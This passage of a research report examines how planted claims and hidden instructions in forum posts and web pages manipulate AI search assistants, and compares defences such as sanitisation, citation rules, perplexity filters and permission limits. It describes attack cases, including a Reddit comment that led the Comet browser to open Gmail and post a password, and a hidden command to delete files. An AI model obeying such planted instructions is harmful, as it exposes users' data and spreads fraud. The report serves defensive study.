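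Some of the alarming examples may have innocent explanations. Sewani classifies one instruction as an attempt to steal a secret key, but the same text includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. The page may therefore be a puzzle. Another example is a request for a poem about corn if the AI can't answer, which would be of little use to an attacker.

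### Why harm is hard to count

An AI product can give different answers to the same question, so a wrong answer may disappear before anyone else sees it. Suppose that a fake number appears in 5 percent of answers to a common question. If an investigator asks the question 20 times, the chance of never seeing the number is:

(1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.36

Suppose a chatbot gives a fake number in 5 percent of its answers to a question. If a million people asked, 50,000 would receive the fake number, yet an investigator who asked 20 times would miss it more than a third of the time. This difficulty arises in practice. When Israeli researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, it closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's responses vary, according to Globes. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. A count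 of officially accepted security flaws would therefore miss this kind of fraud.

The planted page may also be gone by the time someone looks for it. When Couch-Friedman clicked on the Merced and fertility clinic pages that AI Mode had cited, both sites had already removed them. The Points Guy says such results can stay in Google for days or weeks after the page disappears. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages in their study in January 2026, they could no longer find 1,583 (about a third) of the 4,608 instructions that had been in ordinary page elements. A deleted Reddit thread is just as hard for an outsider to examine.

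Deleting posts can hide the evidence of an attack without ending it. The Israeli researchers found that AI systems continued to get fake numbers from archived copies of removed posts.

A wrong answer isn't necessarily the result of an attack. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tested seven AI models on 178 questions about brands. When the models gave a phone number, it matched the one on the company's customer-service page 64 percent of the time. The study also reports 68 percent accuracy for the least accurate model, which is hard to reconcile with the lower overall rate. Many of the cited pages were third-party directories, where a wrong number may be out of date rather than planted.

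Victims often don't know where the number came from, as the Swiss case shows. Scammers were putting fake numbers in ordinary search results long before AI summaries existed, so some people who called a number from an AI Overview might otherwise have called one from a normal listing. Estimating the additional harm from AI would require comparing how often people call scam numbers with and without the summary.

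To show that a planted post changed an answer, researchers would need a saved copy of the post, the answer that used it, and answers to the same question without the post. Zhang and colleagues could make this comparison because they controlled the search results in their simulation. Outsiders don't have that control over ChatGPT or Google. They could record answers before and after a moderator deletes a post, but the system may still have an old copy, and its answers may change for other reasons.

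### Commerce, fraud, pranks and politics

The clearest motive for planting claims on Reddit is commercial. The companies accused of seeding r/Biohackers sell products, and RedRover sells the placements themselves. Advertisers also plant instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instructions that promoted content or products and 48 that tried to get job candidates past automated screening. Unit 42 describes a Costa Rican spa whose website contained instructions for AI systems to write favourable reviews of the spa and compare it well with its competitors.

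Fraud accounts for most of the documented harm to users. A fake support number works on people who are already looking for help and expect to talk about money. The person who answers the phone carries out the fraud, so the AI system doesn't need access to the user's accounts. Fraudulent instructions aimed at an AI agent are more likely to fail, because they only work if the agent can make payments and follows the instructions.

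Much of what Google found consists of pranks and experiments. Google found one website with an instruction for AI systems to "tweet like a bird", and Unit 42 found an instruction to output the word "cabbage" five million times. Most of the destructive commands Google found also seemed to be experiments or jokes by individual website owners. Google expects more serious attacks as AI agents become more capable and therefore more valuable targets.

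None of the four surveys lists political influence as a separate purpose. Khodayari and colleagues drew their categories from the instructions they found, so a large group of political instructions would probably have stood out. But a political campaign has little need to give a model commands. It could post false statements about an opponent in ordinary language, which these searches wouldn't detect. Mochizuki and Noguchi's study of political questions didn't look for planted text either.

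## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Defences against planted instructions have done better in tests than defences against planted claims. Planted instructions often have features that software can look for, while a false recommendation may look exactly like an honest one. Software can also limit what happens if a model obeys a planted instruction.

Here are the main defences, roughly in the order in which a planted comment would meet them:

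| Defence | Against planted claims | Against planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation and identity checks | Remove some | Remove some |
| Search engines' spam rules | Cover them | Cover them, including hidden text |
| Blocking user-written sites | Works on the blocked sites | Works on the blocked sites |
| Cleaning the page | Almost no effect | Stops most in tests |
| Screening for odd writing | Poor results | Catches crude ones |
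| Weighing and comparing sources | Helps in some tests | No direct effect |
| Training models to ignore commands | No direct effect | Helps, but varies by model |
| Checking the finished answer | Helps a little | Helps more |
| Limiting what an assistant can do | Prevents some harm | Prevents more of the harm |

### Removing posts from Reddit

Reddit announced on 6 July 2026 that its automated systems had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* reports that the systems also prevent around 23 million views of spam a day and revoke nearly 2 million fake votes. Reddit examines accounts from creation and uses language models to look for coordinated promotion that its older systems missed.

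These figures count what Reddit caught, so they don't show how much it missed. Reddit may be catching more spam because its tools have improved, as the company says, or because people are posting more of it.

Reddit also says that users saw 20 percent less spam. The Star and Kumari report this as a drop from the same quarter a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports it as a drop from the previous three months.

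The number of people who see a comment is also a poor measure of the risk to grounding, because a search engine only has to collect the comment once. An agency called ReachLLM writes Reddit posts and other content to get its clients into AI answers. According to Kumari, its founder told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some posts within a day of publication, and that Reddit had removed some of the same posts. The founder has a reason to advertise quick results, but if she is right, a moderator who deletes a post after two days may be too late.

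On Reddit, volunteer moderators made more than 52 percent of all post and comment removals between July and December 2025. Reddit is now testing a tool called Rules Hub in over 700 communities. It uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule, instead of searching for keywords (The Next Web, 2026). This may catch promotion that avoids obvious advertising language, but a paid recommendation can use the same words as an honest one, so the text alone may not reveal the payment.

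#### Proving that a poster is human

Reddit has also started asking some accounts to prove that a person runs them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes the chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying this will happen only in "rare" cases, when an account seems automated. The checks use methods such as passkeys and Face ID, and Reddit may restrict an account that fails.

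A passkey can show that a person approved a login, but not that the person has only one account or isn't being paid to post. The checks should therefore make automated posting harder but have little effect on the paid posters that r/Biohackers moderators described.

Reddit could make it harder for banned users to return by asking everyone for identity documents. But people who ask about an illness or a debt may not want to give their names, and their posts are among the first-hand accounts that make forums useful. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit doesn't plan to require users to reveal their real-world identities.

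Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has shown an "[App]" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts. A person can see the label by clicking on the profile, but a model that receives only a search snippet or a chunk of a thread won't get it unless the platform or search tool includes it.

Reddit's efforts to protect its data may also make its moderation harder to check. Willison (2025) quotes a report by The Verge that Reddit would block the Internet Archive from storing most of its pages, because AI companies had been copying Reddit's data from there. This could reduce the number of old copies from which AI systems get deleted posts, but researchers will also have fewer copies to check what moderators removed.

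### Google's spam rules

Google's spam policy has explicitly covered "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" since 15 May 2026. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that this change clarified existing rules rather than adding a new one.

The policy covers several ways of planting instructions, including white text on a white background, off-screen text and text with a font size of zero. It also covers spammy forum posts, blog comments and fake customer-support details. As written, it therefore applies to both attacks.

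Enforcement is harder when the attacker doesn't own the page. Google says that sites that break its rules may rank lower or disappear from results. This is a serious threat to someone who runs a spam site, but someone who posts one comment on Reddit loses little if the thread drops in the rankings. The penalty also reduces the readership of everyone else in the thread.

A separate Google rule covers outside content that a site publishes mainly to exploit the site's existing search ranking. A planted comment benefits from its host's ranking in a similar way, but Google exempts forums and comment sections because their purpose is to publish what users write. Its rule against user-generated spam still applies to them.

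The policy describes what Google may act against, not how often it succeeds. After the July 2026 case of the traveller with Swiss, an investigator still got scam phone numbers from Google's AI Mode, although the policy clarification had been in force since May.

### Blocking user-written pages

A system can avoid planted comments on Reddit by never reading Reddit. This stops both attacks on the blocked sites, however well the attacker writes. Zhang and colleagues tested it by removing their eight user-generated platforms from Co-STORM's search results and repeating all 176 questions:

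| Average per question | All sources | User-written sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Entries in the system's notes | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Citations in the final report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of information | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM didn't search for replacement pages, so it simply worked from fewer sources. The quality score came from Prometheus, a language model that grades text. It averages four grades, for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The diversity measure is one minus the average similarity between the sources:

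diversity = 1 − average cos(source i, source j)

Blocking seems to do little harm to quality, since the quality score fell by about 1 percent even though Co-STORM lost almost a fifth of its pages. An operator who cares mainly about safety could reasonably accept that loss.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that blocking degrades the reports. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and that the diversity measure doesn't fully capture the distinctive features of forum posts, such as first-person stories. A fluent report about cancelling a Comcast contract could get a high grade even if it lacked the one piece of advice that had worked for customers.

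Their criticism of the score is convincing, but it doesn't show that the loss is large. Showing that would require asking people with the problem which report helped them more, or checking how much correct advice appeared only in the blocked threads. The test also covered only Co-STORM. OmniThink reads fewer pages, so losing some of them might affect it more.

The average may also hide differences between subjects. Blocking should do little harm to answers about weight-loss supplements, where few user-written pages recurred, and more to answers about cancelling Comcast or about dating apps, where many did. An operator could therefore block forums for medical questions and allow them for customer service ones, much as Google restricted user-generated content in some AI Overviews in 2024. But an attacker could still plant claims about the subjects for which forums are allowed, many of which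 involve money.

A fixed list also misses small forums and hacked pages on trusted sites, such as those that supplied most of the fake travel numbers.

### Cleaning the page

If a system does read user-written pages, it can remove hidden text before the model sees it. Guo and Wei tested two kinds of cleaning on their OpenRAG-Soc benchmark, along with a rule about citations:

- Sanitisation removes or disarms hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes, and keeps the visible text.
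- Normalisation converts variant forms of characters to standard ones and strips out invisible control characters.
- The citation rule requires the model to cite a passage in every sentence. If a sentence has no citation, the system makes the model write it again.

They report these attack success rates for planted instructions:

| Carrier | No added defence | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All three |
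|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen styling | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitisation lowered the average by 11.8 percentage points and normalisation by 3.6. They mostly work on different carriers, so their effects should roughly add up:

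24.9 − 11.8 − 3.6 = 9.5

Guo and Wei don't give an average for the citation rule alone, but it probably accounts for most of the remaining fall from about 9.5 to 4.7 percent. The results for ARIA labels support this estimate, because sanitisation and normalisation hardly changed the success rate, but all three measures together cut it almost in half.

A rule about citations makes a model less likely to obey commands embedded in web content, probably in part because it keeps the model focused on passages that answer the question. In one example, a user asked how to do something and an image description contained a command to delete all files. With the rule in place, the model declined the command, quoted the relevant steps from the visible text and cited them.

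#### Delay and lost answers

The median undefended answer took about 1,005 milliseconds. Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds and normalisation added 5. At the 95th percentile, they added 154 and 10 milliseconds respectively to a total of 2,080. Few users would notice these delays. The citation rule has no separate figure, but it can be slower because the model sometimes has to write a sentence twice.

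Cleaning also removed some useful material. The share of questions the system could answer fell by 1.8 to 2.2 percentage points with sanitisation and normalisation. Search quality also fell slightly, with the mean reciprocal rank going from 0.462 to 0.450. This measure is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the first relevant result.

These averages may understate the harm to some users. Removing image descriptions can delete a page's only explanation of a chart, and removing every invisible character can damage legitimate text in Indic scripts. Normalisation can also leave look-alike characters in place. NFKC, the standard method that Guo and Wei used, turns a full-width "ａ" into an ordinary "a" but leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged. Catching the Cyrillic letter requires a separate list of look-alikes.

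#### When attackers adapt

Attackers can change their wording after they see a defence. Guo and Wei therefore also ran the defences on their 2,350 real pages, against both the original and the adapted instructions:

| Defence | Original instructions | Adapted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalisation | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitisation | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All three | 4.3% | 5.4% |

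The adapted instructions worked better everywhere, but the three measures together still prevented about 81 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the same proportion as with the original instructions. Guo and Wei leave tests against stronger attackers, who know the system's full prompt, to future work.

Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49 percent were commands in the visible text. Another 31 percent used invisible or look-alike characters inside blocks of code, where the normaliser can leave them in because changing code may break it. In the remaining 20 percent, the user's question resembled the command. If someone asks how to empty a folder and a comment tells the assistant to empty it, the command hardly seems out of place.

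The citation rule was the best single measure against visible commands and reduced their success by 78 percent. Having the model also criticise and rewrite its answer lowered the overall attack success rate by only another 0.6 percentage points, added about 70 milliseconds and lost a further 1.1 percentage points of answers.

#### Why a false recommendation passes through

These defences do little against an ordinary planted claim. The comment about Pellworth Lawn Salt has no hidden markup or strange characters, so sanitisation and normalisation leave it unchanged. It also contains no command for the model to refuse. The model can satisfy the citation rule by citing the comment, so a reader would see a recommendation with a working link to a page containing the same recommendation.

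### Screening for suspicious writing

A filter could instead examine the style of each passage. One standard approach uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word | earlier words))

High perplexity means that the words in a text are hard to predict. Earlier attacks on RAG often used a program to choose words that would rank highly, and the result could be gibberish with high perplexity. A filter could remove such text without analysing its meaning.

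Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of this idea on 300 ordinary forum snippets and 300 length-matched snippets with planted recommendations. The first measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old language model. The second, log-rank, measured how far down GPT-2's list of likely words each actual word appeared. The third, Binoculars, compared the predictions of two models and is normally used to detect AI-written text.

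| Method | Ordinary snippets | Snippets with planted text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity (apparently on a log scale) | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
| Log-rank | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen planted snippet is easier to predict than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The planted snippets were usually easier to predict, so a filter that removed hard-to-predict text would tend to remove ordinary snippets instead.

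Reversing the filter wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one snippet in 1,000 is planted, and the reversed filter catches 60 percent of planted snippets but also flags 35 percent of honest ones. These numbers are invented, but plausible for a filter with an AUROC near 0.65. The filter would remove nearly 600 honest snippets for each planted one, and people who write clearly would lose the most posts.

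In the CiteShade study, Guo found a similar weakness with encyclopedia-style text. Simple planted sentences had a perplexity between 23 and 183, compared with 10.3 for clean text, and were easy to remove. But false articles written by a language model scored 12.2, which is within the normal range. A fluency filter therefore stops careless attacks, but anyone with a chatbot can produce text that passes.

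#### Asking a model to judge each passage

A language model could read every passage and look for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimated the cost from the number of extra model calls:

| System | Extra calls, user-written pages only | Extra calls, all pages |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| STORM | 5.3 | 28.4 |
| OmniThink | 1.4 | 5.9 |

Checking only user-written pages would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of calls, while checking everything would add 33 to 61 percent. The smaller increase looks manageable, but checking only user-written pages would miss text planted on hacked sites. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many planted claims such a judge would catch.

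A small classifier trained for this purpose would cost less per page, but developers would need a large set of posts known to be planted or honest to train it, and no such set exists. They would also have to retrain it as attackers changed their style. It would wrongly flag posts by people who mention a brand because they like it.

### Weighing and comparing sources

A system can tell the model who published each passage so that it can give some sources more weight. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest this can help when sources disagree, especially if developers also train the model to discount repetition. But often no official page contradicts a planted recommendation.

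Attackers can also exploit source weights. Guo notes that defences which score sources by credibility can't help when the model wrongly attributes a false claim to a credible source. They also fail when a scammer puts a phone number on a hacked university page, because a system that trusts universities more will give the number more weight.

Showing authorship could prevent some confusion inside forum threads. If each chunk kept the username, date and account age beside every reply, the model could tell that a vet had written one line and a new account the next. A 2025 study by Abolghasemi and others, which Guo cites, found that authorship labels shifted models' citations by several percentage points. The finding doesn't show that labels make answers more accurate. An attacker can also get a respectable label by buying an old account.

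Comparing sources looks more promising. As the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues showed, planted texts work much less often when the model also reads several passages with the correct answer. A system could apply this to recommendations with a simple rule, such as naming a product only if at least two independent sources mention it:

accept(x) only if independent sources(x) ≥ 2

This defence would have kept the invented restaurant Sol Azteca out of the report about Austin, since every mention came from the planted text. But the software would have to read the pages instead of just counting links, because OmniThink wrongly cited two competitors' websites in support of the restaurant.

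Deciding which sources are independent is difficult. One person can post in ten threads, and a newspaper may repeat a claim that began on Wikipedia. The rule would also leave out true information that only one person has reported so far, such as a new restaurant or a recent fault in a product. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so its effect on their attack is unknown.

### Training models to ignore commands

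Developers can train a model on documents that contain planted commands and reward it for answering the user's question instead of following the commands. They can also mark retrieved text so that the model can recognise it as data, a method called spotlighting. Guo points out that both approaches address instructions in the text but not false statements.

His tests of six small open models show the difference. In one version, the attacker's source instructed the model to give a false answer, and in another it was a false article with no instructions.

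| Model | False answers after an instruction | False answers after a false article |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 27% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 85% |

The false article worked better on every model except Gemma. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Guo had tested drafts of the articles on one of the models and kept those that worked. But it shows why training a model to ignore commands would leave much of the problem unsolved.

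Gemma-4-E4B, a 2026 model, gave the attacker's answer most often after an instruction, and some of its answers repeated the instruction word for word. Guo describes it as the best model in the test at following instructions. Training a model to follow instructions better may also make it more likely to follow instructions from strangers, unless the training teaches it whose instructions to follow.

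These rates don't apply to the large models behind commercial assistants, which may have had much more training of this kind. They also come from a test with only three short sources, and the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested on whole web pages obeyed far less often. Other attacks might succeed more often against the same models, so neither result gives a general rate for current products.

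AI developers also publish results for their own models in system cards, the reports that accompany new releases. A low rate in one of these depends on how the developer ran the test. An attack may count as a failure if the model begins to obey and then stops, and extra filters may have been switched on. The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has an independent probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

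P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each comment has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 different comments works is about 63 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist a similar one. But an attacker can test comments on their own copy of an assistant and post only the one that works.

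### Checking the finished answer

An operator can also look for signs of an attack in the answer, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the planted text changed the reports too little for them to stand out. The similarity in meaning between manipulated and clean reports on the same question was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the system, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 between clean reports on different questions about the same topic.

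This makes a simple plausibility check useless, but the attack passed an easy test, since two reports on the same question should normally resemble each other more than reports on different questions do. A stricter test would run the same question twice without an attack and use the similarity between those two reports as the standard. Even then, an operator would need a report free of planted text, and usually has no way to know which report is clean.

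Checking the citations works badly too. Guo had a language model judge whether each cited source supported the sentence that cited it. The check rejected most of the false answers that credited a trusted source, but it also rejected 59 percent of the citations in clean answers. Many of those citations were in sentences such as "this information is from source 2", which make no factual claim.

Guo proposes a defence based on his influence test, which removes one source at a time. If the model didn't cite the most influential source, the system discards that source and writes a new answer.

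On the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this defence cut the share of false answers that credited the trusted source from 13 to 3 percent when the planted text contained an instruction. When the text looked like ordinary reference prose, the share fell only from 13 to 7 percent. The false-alarm rates among answers with citations were 6.4 and 15.2 percent. Accuracy on clean questions stayed the same, and the correct answer was restored in roughly 40 percent of flagged cases.

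With three sources, the check takes four model runs per answer. Checking all 28 pages that STORM retrieves for a typical question would take about 29 runs. The alarm threshold also has to suit the model. On models that cite more readily, the threshold from the first model gave false-alarm rates of 28 to 45 percent.

The method is meant to catch answers that cite the wrong source. If a model recommends Pellworth Lawn Salt because of a comment and links to that comment, the cited source is the one that influenced the answer, so the method does not flag the answer.

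### Limiting what an assistant can do

Because training can't guarantee that a model will ignore every command, developers can also restrict what an obedient model is able to do. For an attack on a user's accounts to succeed, three things have to happen:

P(harm) = P(model reads the command) × P(model obeys) × P(software allows the action)

A fixed rule in ordinary software can bring the last factor close to zero for a particular action, however persuasive the comment is. In the attack on the Comet browser, for example, summarising the Reddit thread in a separate browser session without the user's logins would have prevented the assistant from opening their Gmail. Requiring the user's permission to post would have given them a chance to stop the assistant from publishing the password.

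Restricting web access can help prevent data leaks. An assistant can leak data just by opening a link, because the address it requests may contain the data. OpenAI offers developers a tool that reads only stored copies of pages, so it doesn't send such a request to the attacker's server. But the stored copy of a forum thread still contains the planted comment, so the model can still repeat a false claim.

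Permission requests can also limit the harm from planted claims. If an assistant has to ask before it buys a lawn product, the user can check whether the product is safe for dogs. This only works if the user checks, and people who see many requests may start approving them without reading.

The main drawback is that the assistant becomes less useful. Someone who only wants a summary of a Reddit thread loses nothing if the assistant can't open their email. But someone who asks it to read the replies to their post, check a booking in their inbox and write an answer needs it to combine, in one task, the abilities that the Comet attack used: reading strangers' text, opening private mail and posting in public.
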